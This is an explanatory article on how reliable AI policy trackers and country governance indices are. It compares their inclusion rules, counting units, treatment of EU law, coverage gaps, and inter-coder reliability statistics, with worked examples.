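# How reliable are cross-national AI governance indices and regulation trackers?

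## What AI policy trackers and country indices are

Governments have issued well over a thousand AI strategies, guidelines, laws and programmes. Universities, consultancies and international bodies publish two main kinds of reference to keep track of them. A tracker is a maintained list or database of AI laws, policies and proposals, usually organised by jurisdiction. An index is a set of country scores or ranks computed from several indicators, which are individual measured items such as whether a country has a national AI strategy. Officials, journalists and companies rely on both to compare countries, since hardly anyone can read all the original documents.

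The results depend heavily on the source, as India's case shows. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank India 27th of 195 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index, which they compile for the British consultancy Oxford Insights. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) placed it third in the Global AI Vibrancy ranking, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*. In that ranking, the United States scored 78.6 and China 36.95, while India, according to AI Spectrum India, scored 21.59. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, placed India among the "Foundation Seekers", their term for countries with fairly low scores in all four areas they assess. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index Report, records one AI law in India from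 2016 to 2025.

The Stanford and Oxford indices measure different things, though Telecomlive's *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* treated India's Oxford rank as a sobering corrective to its Stanford one. Stanford HAI measures the strength of a country's AI sector. For the Oxford index, Iida and colleagues assess how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and they gave India 96 out of 100 for policy capacity but only 64 for governance. This difference in subject doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The Oxford pillar closest to Stanford's subject covers the maturity and spread of the AI sector. It is India's weakest pillar, at about 55, and two dozen countries score higher on it. Population size may explain part of the remaining disagreement, because totals of papers or engineers favour large countries. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the method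 paper for Stanford's ranking, small countries such as Singapore move up when the researchers count per head.

### What each kind of source sets out to record

Legal inventories help people find the rules. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body, publishes one for its profession. Its *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, by Simpson, Denney and colleagues, covers a subset of jurisdictions, mixes laws with strategies and voluntary guidelines, and is, by its own account, incomplete. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger inventory. According to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, it holds over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, compared with just over 1,000 in its predecessor, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021). OECD analysts and officials appointed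 by governments as contact points submit the entries. An "initiative" need not be a law; for example, one row in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) describes the Navigator itself.

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, contains the full text of laws, regulations and standards. Staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, collect the documents, divide most of them into segments, and tag the text using a list of 77 themes. An analyst can use the archive to find documents that impose fines or address bias. The Observatory's *Documentation* describes the collection as skewed towards recent American law and policy.

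Readiness and preparedness indices aim to measure a country's capacity to use AI well. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) built its AI Preparedness Index almost entirely from general statistics that other bodies had already gathered. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira) lists the index's components, which include fixed telephone lines, the mean tariff rate and a postal reliability score. Very little of the index concerns AI law; the closest component is a World Economic Forum measure of how well a country's legal framework adapts to digital business.

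Capacity rankings measure how much AI activity a country has. Stanford HAI's ranking draws on research papers, patents and private investment, while the one from Tortoise Media, a British news company, scores investment, innovation and implementation. WITSA (2026), a federation of technology industry associations, later added an index of 128 economies, with data up to 14 August 2026.

Governance and responsible-AI indices come closest to assessing policy itself. The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) uses human rights as its standard. Zeng and colleagues hold that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development, so they score research and industry alongside laws. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) scores countries on twelve questions, giving one point for yes, half a point for partly and none for no. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*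 (2025) runs to almost 1,500 pages. These teams all describe their subject as AI governance or responsible AI, but a country could do well by one of their standards and badly by another without any team having made a mistake.

| Source and kind | Maker, and outside funders where named | Coverage | Latest edition | Reported or intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Law and Policy Tracker (legal inventory) | IAPP | Selected jurisdictions on six continents | Full update reported February 2026 | Privacy and AI governance staff |
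| OECD.AI Policy Navigator (legal inventory) | OECD; European Commission also behind its predecessor | Over 80 jurisdictions and organisations | Running | National officials, researchers |
| AGORA (document archive) | Emerging Technology Observatory | Mostly United States | Running | Government, academia, business |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 195 countries, 69 indicators | 2025, corrected January 2026 | National governments, UNESCO, G20 |
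| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 174 countries, 28 indicators | 2023 | Policymakers |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (capacity ranking) | Stanford HAI | 36 countries | 2025; next due by end of 2026 | Policymakers, researchers, press |
| Global AI Index (capacity ranking) | Tortoise Media | 83 countries, 122 indicators | 2024 | Policymakers |
| GIRAI (responsible AI) | Global Center on AI Governance; Canadian and US aid funds, French support (first edition) | 135 countries | 2026 | Policymakers, rights advocates |
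| AGILE Index (governance) | Four Chinese research bodies; Chinese national and Beijing city science funds | 40 countries, 43 indicators | 2025 | Governments |

The IMF and Tortoise figures come from Puerta Pereira's comparison. For GIRAI, EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the second edition covers 135 countries, and the Global Center on AI Governance reports that more than 150 researchers collected and checked the evidence. IDRC (Canada's International Development Research Centre) lists itself, Global Affairs Canada and the United States Agency for International Development as the funders of the first edition. AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* describes a further project in support of the second. Stanford HAI promises the next edition of the Vibrancy Tool in *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

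Several producers have ties to the governments they cover. Chinese public money funded the AGILE Index, in which China rose to first place in 2025. Oxford Insights advises governments on AI, and its chief executive says in the index that it has supported many of them. Governments supply part of the OECD's record of their own policies. These ties are a reason to check the results, but they are not evidence of bias. They can also make the information more complete, because a ministry official will often know about a guideline that no outside researcher would find.

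### Binding and non-binding instruments

An instrument is a single law, regulation, strategy, guideline or other official document. Binding instruments (hard law) create legal duties, while non-binding ones (soft law, including most strategies) only offer guidance. For example, the European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, but the code of practice that helps them meet those duties is voluntary.

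The World Bank's *Global Trends in AI Governance* treats soft law and hard law as separate tools, alongside industry self-governance and regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let firms test products under a regulator's supervision). Index makers disagree about how much the distinction between soft and hard law should matter. The Global Center on AI Governance sees a widening gap between countries that turn commitments into enforceable rules and those that rely mainly on principles and strategies. Iida and colleagues, by contrast, accept that one government may achieve through soft law what another achieves by statute, and they try to credit both approaches.

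The label "binding" does not specify who has the duties. Japan's 2025 AI act is a statute, but according to Stanford HAI, it sets out responsibilities for promoting AI, requires the government to write a basic plan and creates a headquarters under the prime minister. The word "law" may lead a company to expect more penalties than the act contains. The Emerging Technology Observatory has a field where staff record whether a document applies mainly to government or to private parties.

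### From a law to a country's score

Stanford HAI describes South Korea's AI Framework Act as the legal basis for the country's AI strategy, support to industry and standards meant to build public trust. To get from the Act's official text to an international ranking, people make a series of decisions, and each can introduce error.

An analyst must first find the Act and usually read it in translation, and may work from an outdated version or a loose English translation. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that the texts in its archive are unofficial copies and may differ from the official ones.

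A tracker's compilers then have to decide whether the Act qualifies for inclusion and what one row stands for. The second choice can change the totals a great deal. Stanford HAI takes its law counts from a tracker named Digital Policy Alert and counts an omnibus law with many AI provisions as a single law, while the Emerging Technology Observatory splits such packages into separate documents. Clerical errors also occur at this stage. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, a count of entries in the OECD's earlier database, excluded blank and duplicate records, among them a second entry for Argentina's national AI plan.

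The next step is coding, in which people or models use a coding scheme, a written set of categories and rules, to turn documents into data. For the Act, they must decide whether it addresses safety, whether it carries penalties and whom it covers. At the Emerging Technology Observatory, a language model drafts the summaries, a person assigns the themes and a second person reviews the whole document. The organisation still names inconsistent tagging as a risk, but that warning does not show how often the taggers disagree.

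Counting the entries in a tracker turns them into an indicator. Stanford HAI counts 17 AI laws in South Korea between 2016 and 2025, second only to the 25 in the United States. The total gives a framework law for the whole economy the same weight as a minor amendment, and Stanford HAI itself cautions that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. It also changed its counting method between the 2025 and 2026 reports, so a country's number may have changed even if its laws did not.

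Last, the indicator feeds into a country's score. In the edition of the Vibrancy Tool that Puerta Pereira describes, the number of AI laws passed is one of three indicators in the policy and governance pillar, and the overall score is a weighted average of all the pillars. Stanford HAI sets the weights by judgement, although users can choose their own. One more Korean law would therefore change Korea's overall score by an amount that depends very little on the law's content. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) has since revised and shortened the list of indicators.

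Executive Order 14110 shows how a policy change can affect a country's ranking. President Biden issued it in 2023 to set out a federal framework for AI safety, including reporting requirements for advanced models, and President Trump revoked it in early 2025. Zeng and colleagues lowered the United States' score on an indicator of AI legislation as a result, and they name this softer line on AI law as the main reason the country fell from first place to second. The lower score reflects a real event, but their scheme assumes, rather than tests, that the repeal made American governance worse.

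Published scores can be wrong even when the method is sound. Oxford Insights released its 2025 index in December 2025 with incorrect scores and ranks, then replaced the report in January and noted the correction in a footnote. By then the original figures were already circulating. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) reports the Philippines in 49th place, but the corrected table puts it 43rd. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* reports Egypt in 51st place, but it is now 52nd.

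Reports of India's rise are also inconsistent. AI Spectrum India reported that the country climbed from seventh place to third, but Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking* had put it in the top five a year earlier. Stanford HAI may have recalculated the earlier year's ranking with its new indicators, which would explain the mismatch, but this is a guess.

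### Reliability and validity

Errors of this kind raise questions about a measure's reliability and its validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. When people do the measuring, the usual test is inter-coder reliability, the extent to which independent coders give the same item the same code, beyond what chance would produce. A measure is valid if it captures what it is said to measure.

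Two researchers checking whether each of 40 countries has published a national AI strategy would probably agree almost every time, so the measure is reliable. But having a strategy doesn't show how well a country governs AI. Zeng and colleagues found that all 40 countries they assessed had one, so the item cannot distinguish well-governed countries from badly governed ones. Stanford HAI, which uses Oxford Insights' data on strategies, asks readers to treat strategies as a sign of policy intent, not progress.

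The editor could instead ask the researchers to rate from one to five how strictly each country controls AI. The ratings would be closer to what readers want to know, but the two researchers would probably disagree much more often, because "strictly" leaves so much to judgement. Producers of indices constantly have to choose between measuring what readers care about and getting consistent ratings, which helps explain why so many of them prefer to count documents.

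A count of AI laws can miss other forms of regulation, as it does in China. Stanford HAI counts one AI law in China over ten years, the same as in India. The timeline in the same chapter includes the mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content that Chinese regulators completed in March 2025, but a count of bills passed by a legislature leaves these out. Zeng and colleagues, who look at policy more broadly, rank China first of 40. The figure of one law may be reliable, in that anyone who carefully applied Stanford HAI's definition would reach it, and still be a poor guide to how much the Chinese state regulates AI.

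## What gets recorded as an AI policy, and what is left out

Stanford HAI lists only one AI law for China because of a decision about what to count. Everyone who compiles a tracker makes such a decision, which can determine much of a country's total before anyone reads a document. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, presented an archive of just over 330 instruments. They complained that the makers of earlier trackers, including the IAPP and the OECD, tend not to publish their criteria for including or excluding documents.

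### The inclusion rules

The Emerging Technology Observatory's staff accept documents into AGORA that "directly and substantively address the development, deployment, or use" of AI. Arnold and colleagues explain that a bill does not address AI substantively if it mentions the technology only in passing, or only in the findings that open many congressional bills. The phrase "artificial intelligence" need not appear, so documents on machine learning, algorithmic decisions, self-driving vehicles or synthetic media can qualify.

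The word "directly" excludes most laws that predate modern machine learning, even those that apply to AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory gives the example of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which is out of scope, although federal guidance applying the Act to racially discriminatory AI would be in scope. An employer whose hiring software discriminates by race could be breaking the Act, but a search of AGORA alone would return nothing older than the recent guidance. Securities regulation and tort law, under which people sue for harm done to them, are also out of scope, although tort law may matter for the developers of the most capable models.

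AGORA leans towards the United States because its staff prioritise American federal documents. They aim to add every federal law and regulation since 2020, proposed or enacted, within a few months. They gather documents from American states and from other countries ad hoc, and warn that these may not be representative. Comparing the numbers of American and Kenyan documents in AGORA would therefore mostly measure where the staff have looked. The screening process is also a weakness. Arnold and colleagues report that one person decides whether a document enters the archive, although two people review its themes. They hope to add a second screener if they have the capacity.

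The OECD's rule is much looser. *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), the OECD's entry for its database, describes a platform where governments share "policies and initiatives related to AI governance". According to the OECD's *Guidance to National Contact Points contributing to the OECD database*, governments' contact points answer questions about each initiative, such as which OECD principles it addresses, whether it receives private funding and whether anyone has evaluated it.

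This arrangement excludes very few policies because of their legal form, but it leaves a lot to the officials' judgment. One ministry might enter its national strategy as a single initiative, while another might enter a dozen programmes under a similar strategy. The OECD's analysts also add and update entries, which may reduce some of these differences. *Introducing GAIIN* describes a planned OECD interface that would let contact points contribute directly, which may soon give them more influence.

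Simpson and colleagues at the IAPP record "legislative or policy developments or both in a subset of jurisdictions". The omissions are mainly countries, and the January 2026 edition has 29 rows. Unlike the Observatory, the IAPP tracker gives general law its own column. Australia's row lists the Patents Act, the Copyright Act, the Privacy Act and the Competition and Consumer Act, and Argentina's lists the data protection law. The Australian row gives a fuller picture of the law that applies to AI than a search for AI statutes would.

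Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contains two counts of AI laws, with different rules. The international count, produced with Digital Policy Alert, covers "enacted legislation, not proposed or pending bills" in the G20, a group of large economies. A software agent searches a fixed list of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm". A language model then analyses the candidate texts, and Stanford HAI's staff check every law on the resulting list by hand. They can remove laws that don't belong, but this check can't find laws the software missed. Our World in Data also publishes the figures in *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), where its editors list the search terms beside the data and warn that the total may understate the amount of policymaking.

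Stanford HAI's second count covers the fifty American states and includes only bills whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Stanford HAI accepts that this probably captures only part of state policy. In the AGORA codebook, Arnold and colleagues illustrate the theme of bias with a rule that forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" without a recent bias audit. The quoted passage never mentions artificial intelligence. A state law written entirely in such language would qualify for AGORA but not for Stanford HAI's count.

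The two Stanford counts also show how much lawmaking a national total can leave out. G20 countries passed 11 AI laws in 2025, while American states passed 150. California alone has enacted 62 since 2016, but the international count lists only 25 for the United States, so that figure cannot include state laws. A federation that regulates through its states will look less active than a country whose national parliament passes the same rules.

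A count of bills also misses binding rules made outside a legislature, such as China's labelling rules. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched for rules on general-purpose AI (models able to perform many different tasks) in places with no frontier developer. In Brazil they found a 2025 resolution that binds the courts in their own use of AI, issued by the National Council of Justice rather than a legislature.

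### What one row stands for

The number of entries also depends on what counts as one entry. The United States Congress passes a very long defence authorisation act every year. Most of it is unrelated to AI, but recent acts have contained scattered AI provisions. Each act can add only one law to Stanford HAI's total but many documents to AGORA, because the Emerging Technology Observatory splits it by subject.

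South Korea looks different in each source because each counts a different unit. Simpson and colleagues give it one row, Stanford HAI credits it with 17 laws, and Schwab and colleagues, who record individual provisions, find five binding Korean provisions on the assessment of systemic risk alone. All of these figures could be correct, but they can't be added together, and a ranking of countries by one unit may not match a ranking by another.

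Recording smaller units shows more detail but distorts the totals in its own way. Schwab and colleagues normally make one record for each section of an instrument that falls within their scope. They warn that their totals therefore show where rules are dense, not where obligations are strong. A loosely drafted guideline with eight relevant sections would produce more records than a statute that imposes one strict duty in a single section.

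### One regulation in twenty-one countries

The EU AI Act is the hardest law to count by country because one legislature passed it but it binds people in every member state. Compilers have handled it in at least four ways.

| Source | How the makers record EU law |
|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues (IAPP) | One row for the EU and none for any member state |
| Stanford HAI (international count) | Totals for individual countries, with no bar for the EU |
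| Adams and colleagues (GIRAI) | Credit to each member state for binding EU law |
| Schwab and colleagues | One row for the EU, and separate rows for French and German domestic law |

The choice made the largest difference in the second edition of GIRAI, the responsible-AI index. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) counted 76 gains in enforceability since the first edition. A gain is, roughly, a case in which binding rules came to cover a topic in a particular country. The report attributes 51 of the 76, about two-thirds, mainly to the AI Act and partly to other EU regulations. Those 51 gains cover 21 member states and ten topics. Countries in the Global South account for nine of the 76.

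If the team had counted the EU as one jurisdiction, the 51 gains would have shrunk to at most ten, one for each topic, and the world total would have fallen from 76 to at most 35. The Global South's share would have risen from 12 per cent to at least a quarter, with no change in any country's law.

Adams and colleagues have a good reason for their choice, because their index measures whether people have protections that a government must honour. A resident of Lithuania has the same rights under the AI Act as under a Lithuanian statute. They accept an international instrument only where it binds at national level, so a government gets no credit for signing a declaration and then ignoring it. They discussed how to treat EU law with all the researchers covering EU countries, and they assess implementation separately in each member state.

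The team acknowledges that the shared framework makes it hard to compare EU members on equal terms with countries that write their own rules, and thinks it may have hidden how little progress other countries made on enforceable law. EU members take fifteen of the top twenty places, and the team attributes much of their strong performance to the regional regulations. Norway, outside the EU, comes first. The 51 gains are sound evidence of the protections Europeans have but poor evidence that 21 governments each decided to regulate.

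Schwab and colleagues avoid this problem by separating what a country "has authored rather than inherited". Germany's domestic instruments contain one definition of general-purpose AI or a related class, which covers one of the six features the team looks for. With the EU's five definitions added, Germany covers all six. Because the team kept the two records apart, readers can use whichever figure suits their question.

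### Blanks and confirmed absences

An empty cell in a tracker can mean that nobody searched, that a search found nothing, or that no such rule exists. Readers often assume the last, and compilers differ in how well they guard against this mistake. The IAPP notes beside its map that shading shows which jurisdictions the tracker covers, not how active countries are. Stanford HAI's map puts countries outside the G20 in a separate category from zero. On *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the OECD asks visitors to report initiatives missing for their country, which is sensible but doesn't tell readers which blanks to distrust.

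Stanford HAI's search was careful, but the institute overstates the result when it reports that Missouri and Rhode Island "have not enacted any AI-related legislation to date". Its method supports only the narrower claim that the search found no bill enacted in either state containing the phrase "artificial intelligence".

Schwab and colleagues argue that existing work does not distinguish a country that considered a duty and declined to impose it from one that nobody examined. They propose recording a "confirmed absence" when a defined search has been completed and found no provision. For each jurisdiction, a researcher used the same search terms to search official gazettes, statute databases, and the websites of the responsible ministries and regulators. An outside expert then reviewed the findings. The team recorded an absence only if this process found nothing in the area concerned. If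 they could not complete the search, or doubted that they had seen the relevant material, they entered "coverage uncertain" and investigated further.

Sources differ in how they record a lack of AI rules, as South Africa shows. The IAPP tracker has no row for South Africa, so its readers learn nothing about the country. Stanford HAI's bar chart has no bar for it either, but because South Africa belongs to the G20, this suggests that the software found no enacted law. Schwab and colleagues list a confirmed absence in all four areas they studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Their only candidate was a draft national AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026. They call the result a finding about South Africa rather than a gap in their mapping.

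Confirming that a rule is absent takes a lot of work, and the result is still limited. The researchers looked only for rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so their finding does not mean that South Africa has no law on AI in general. They also left out defence and national security, because governments often do not publish those instruments and outsiders could not tell a secret rule from a missing one. Five researchers spent more than seven weeks on twenty jurisdictions and four subjects, and still needed outside experts for every jurisdiction. Given that workload, the makers of an index of 195 countries might leave entries blank instead of confirming that no rule exists.

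### Languages and visibility

Whether an index or tracker includes a country can depend on who is available to read its laws. Adams and colleagues chose their 135 countries based on where they could recruit suitable researchers and where they already had partner institutions. Schwab and colleagues considered their own languages when choosing jurisdictions, but nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough. For those languages, they used machine translation, translated passages back to check them, and had experts settle differences. The Observatory says it needs resources to cover more languages. Keyword searches also depend on language skills, because someone must supply the terms that legislators use in each language.

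Many of the gaps are in Africa and Latin America. Stanford HAI's count covers only the G20, which leaves out nine of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, including Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. The IAPP covers these four, but the only other African countries it lists are Egypt and Mauritius. Ethiopia appears in neither source, although Adams and colleagues report that its 2024 data protection law requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and lets people contest decisions made solely by machines. They also find that Peru's 2025 decree sets binding rules in several areas, including a ban on manipulative uses of AI, but Stanford HAI's count excludes it because Peru is outside the G20 and a decree is not a bill.

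Counting only enacted law also leaves out proposed rules. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and everything they recorded for Nigeria and Chile was still a proposal. Leaving out these bills suits a reader who wants to know what companies must do today, but it would badly mislead one who wants to know whether African and Latin American governments are trying to regulate AI developers. AGORA and the IAPP tracker both include proposals, but Stanford HAI's count does not.

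Openness can also hurt a country's record. GIRAI's researchers lowered a country's score if they found credible reports of its government using AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance. They found cases in 35 countries, including Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that misuse may go unreported where civil society is weak or information is hard to obtain, and that more transparent countries may suffer from "detection bias". They respond that the list also includes Belarus, China and Myanmar, which shows that researchers can gather such evidence in very different conditions. This is a fair reply to the charge that the exercise is impossible, but it doesn't settle whether a country with a clean record behaved well or kept its systems hidden.

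Anyone can verify the omissions described here by checking which countries and documents a source contains. Their effect on comparisons between countries is mostly inferred from how the sources are designed. To measure it, someone would have to search the missing countries for AI policies and recalculate the results.

### The case for narrow rules

The makers of these sources defend narrow inclusion rules because they make records comparable. The Emerging Technology Observatory calls the older general law that bears on AI "a potentially unbounded set", and notes that people can dispute whether any particular document belongs in it. Leaving that law out makes the dataset less complete but gives it clearer limits. The staff do include guidance that applies older laws to AI, and they tell users that the dataset cannot replace careful research on a region or sector. Stanford HAI similarly says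 that using a single phrase keeps its state data consistent.

This defence is strongest when the places being compared make law in the same way. California and Maryland both have legislatures that pass statutes in English, so a gap of 62 bills to 28 probably reflects a real difference in how often they legislate on AI. The defence also holds when comparing one jurisdiction over time. If the Observatory's staff have achieved their aim of compiling a complete federal record since 2020, a researcher can use AGORA to see whether Congress has proposed fines more often in recent years.

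The defence is much weaker when countries put similar rules into different kinds of document. Stanford HAI counts two AI laws in Australia. Schwab and colleagues found that a 2024 Australian online safety standard, which is not a bill, defines a class of general-purpose AI and binds suppliers of internet services. Across their sample, four in five of the public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. This is evidence that a good deal of AI governance runs through institutions that a search for new AI laws could overlook.

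Compilers can test whether their results depend on their inclusion rule. Schwab and colleagues had included twelve instruments only because these define generative AI, and worried that they might explain why so many of the rules they found concern the use of AI products rather than the building of models. They repeated the main analysis without the twelve, which held 12 per cent of the provisions they had found, and the pattern became stronger. Stanford HAI could test its state count in the same way, by adding phrases such as "automated decision" to the search and checking whether the order of the states changes.

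## Whether two coders would give the same answer

After a document enters a tracker, someone has to decide what it covers. Staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory answer 77 yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it addresses bias or provides for fines. Researchers then count the answers. If two careful readers would often answer differently, the counts depend partly on who read which document.

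Tests of inter-coder reliability measure this, and their results can look good or poor depending on which statistic the researchers choose.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of documents on which the coders gave the same answer. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) reports that a language model's extracts from policy evaluations agreed with human coding about 85 per cent of the time. Whether 85 per cent is good depends on how often the right answer is yes. Suppose 5 documents in 100 deal with catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design. A coder who answered no every time without opening the documents would agree with a careful coder on 95 of them.

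Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of documents on which the two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same proportion of yes answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, as happens with the coder who never opened the documents.

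Take two coders who judge 100 documents for a rare topic. Both say yes to 2 documents and both say no to 92. The first coder alone says yes to 3 others, and the second coder alone says yes to a different 3. They agree on 94 documents, so p_o is 0.94. Each coder said yes to 5 documents in all. At random, both would say yes to a given document with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would say no with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Adding these gives a p_e of 0.905, so:

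κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the topic is common. Both coders say yes to 47 documents and no to another 47. As before, they disagree on the other 6, with each coder saying yes to 3 of them. They still agree on 94 documents, but each says yes to 50 of the 100, so p_e is only 0.5. Kappa is 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88.

| | Rare topic | Common topic |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 47 |
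| Both say no | 92 | 47 |
| Only one says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Guilford's g | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Documents that both marked, as a share of those that either marked | 25% | 89% |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected from pooling all the coders' answers and reassigning them at random. In this example alpha almost equals kappa, but alpha also works with more than two coders, with missing answers, and with scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

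The table's other two statistics estimate chance agreement differently. Guilford's g assumes that coders guessing on a yes-or-no question would agree half the time, however rare the topic. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate that shrinks as a topic becomes rarer, so it is higher for the rare topic than for the common one. Researchers who prefer AC1 object that kappa can be low even when coders agree on nearly everything. Their objection is reasonable, because recognising that 92 documents are irrelevant takes work. But someone looking for documents on catastrophic risk cares mostly about the yes answers, and in the rare case the coders agreed on only two of the eight documents that at least one of them marked.

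Rare topics are therefore the hardest to code reliably. Many researchers ask for a kappa of about 0.8, which the coders could reach while disagreeing on 10 documents in 100 for the common topic but only about 2 for the rare one. Catastrophic risk is likely to be a rare code in any general collection of AI law. It is also hard to apply, because a coder has to decide whether it covers, for example, a clause on protecting power grids from cyberattack.

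Totals can hide disagreement between coders. In the rare case, each coder reports five documents, but their lists share only two entries. A tracker that published only the total would look consistent, and the disagreement would show up once someone sorted the documents by country.

In a small collection, a single disagreement can also change the figures noticeably. *From Vision to Validation* (Albous and Anouze, 2025) compares the ethical principles in the national AI strategies of six Gulf states. Part of the calculation weights each principle by the natural logarithm of six divided by the number of strategies that mention it. If one reader finds a principle in one strategy and another finds it in two, the weight falls from 1.79 to 1.10.

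### The Observatory's test of its own coders

The Emerging Technology Observatory does publish a test of this kind for AGORA. Arnold and colleagues describe its annotation rules. The codebook defines most of the 77 codes and gives sample text and keywords for the harder ones. Annotators should consider only the operative text, count only what it states or clearly implies, and ignore anything unrelated to AI. A second person reviews the coding and discusses any disagreements with the first, and the two roles rotate so that one person's habits do not shape the whole archive. The project's leaders settle any remaining disputes, and the team keeps a searchable record of past questions and answers.

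To test agreement, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs, each made up of an annotator and a reviewer. This was a sensible design because it tested the finished coding that users of the archive see instead of one person's first reading. They report that agreement averaged 91.4 on Guilford's g, with individual codes ranging from 71.4 to a perfect score, and 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, with a range from 0.43 to 1. They describe the agreement as variable but generally substantial.

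Those figures can't both be right as labelled. For a yes-or-no code and two coders, Guilford's g equals twice the percent agreement minus one, and AC1 can never be lower than g on the same answers, but the published AC1 is lower. The numbers fit if the labels are off by one place, so that 91.4 is percent agreement and 0.83 is Guilford's g. Twice 0.914 minus one is 0.83, and the same calculation turns the lowest figure, 0.714, into 0.43. If this inference from the arithmetic is correct, the real AC1 would be higher than the published one.

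On this reading, the two pairs gave the same answer about 91 times in 100, and on the worst code they disagreed about 6 of the 21 documents. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be lower. An average document in the archive receives about 10 of the 77 codes, so roughly 13 per cent of the answers are yes. If the test documents were typical, the pairs would have agreed about 77 per cent of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of a little over 0.6 across all the answers. That is respectable for a difficult task done by a team that includes undergraduate and graduate students, but anyone relying on a particular tag should read the document.

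The test was too small to show much about agreement on rare codes. A topic that appears in one document in twenty would turn up about once among 21 documents, with a one in three chance of not turning up at all. The test dates from 2024, when the team had fully annotated only 168 documents, 140 of them US federal laws and regulations or parts of them. The archive now holds more than 1,000. The test also didn't cover the decision to admit a document to the archive.

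### What other producers check

For GIRAI, the responsible-AI index, Adams and colleagues had researchers study individual countries and gather more than 68,000 data points, or about 500 per country. Coordinators and global reviewers worked alongside them, and a statistician reviewed the index. For each policy topic, the researchers recorded details such as whether a framework is binding, whether the government consulted outsiders when drafting it, and whether it has a budget and a body to carry it out. Some of these items are close to plain facts, but others require more judgment, such as whether there is credible evidence that a government has put a policy into practice.

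Local researchers can find and read documents that an outsider would miss. But if different people code different countries, a gap between two countries' scores may come partly from differences between the coders. One researcher might accept a ministry's announcement of a training programme as evidence of implementation, while another might require evidence that the programme ran. A global reviewer who looks at many countries is more likely to notice this than a statistical review, which uses the scores and not the documents behind them.

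Differences of this kind could affect one of the index's main findings. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for 55 per cent of active frameworks worldwide, but for only 45 per cent in the Global South. The reliability of that gap depends on whether two researchers would recognise the same evidence. Having two people who know a country's language and law code it separately would test this directly, although suitable pairs are hard to find for 135 countries. The concern that researchers would differ comes from the design of the index, and the team's joint discussion of EU law may have reduced it for EU members.

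The OECD relies on government contact points, and an official who describes their own government's initiative has an interest in the answer. Two officials from the same ministry might agree closely and both be generous. A better check would compare the official's answer with that of an outside reader, such as an OECD analyst.

The IAPP's tracker sorts laws and policies under headings without scoring them, so its compilers mostly judge what to list and where. Oxford Insights faces harder judgements in its readiness index, because it tries to credit soft law as well as statutes. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a guideline achieves as much as a statute.

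Arnold and colleagues criticised earlier trackers for publishing neither their inclusion criteria nor the definitions of the labels they attach to documents. Without those definitions, outsiders can't repeat the coding to see whether they get the same result. The team was launching a competing product, and its criticism predates the OECD's current database.

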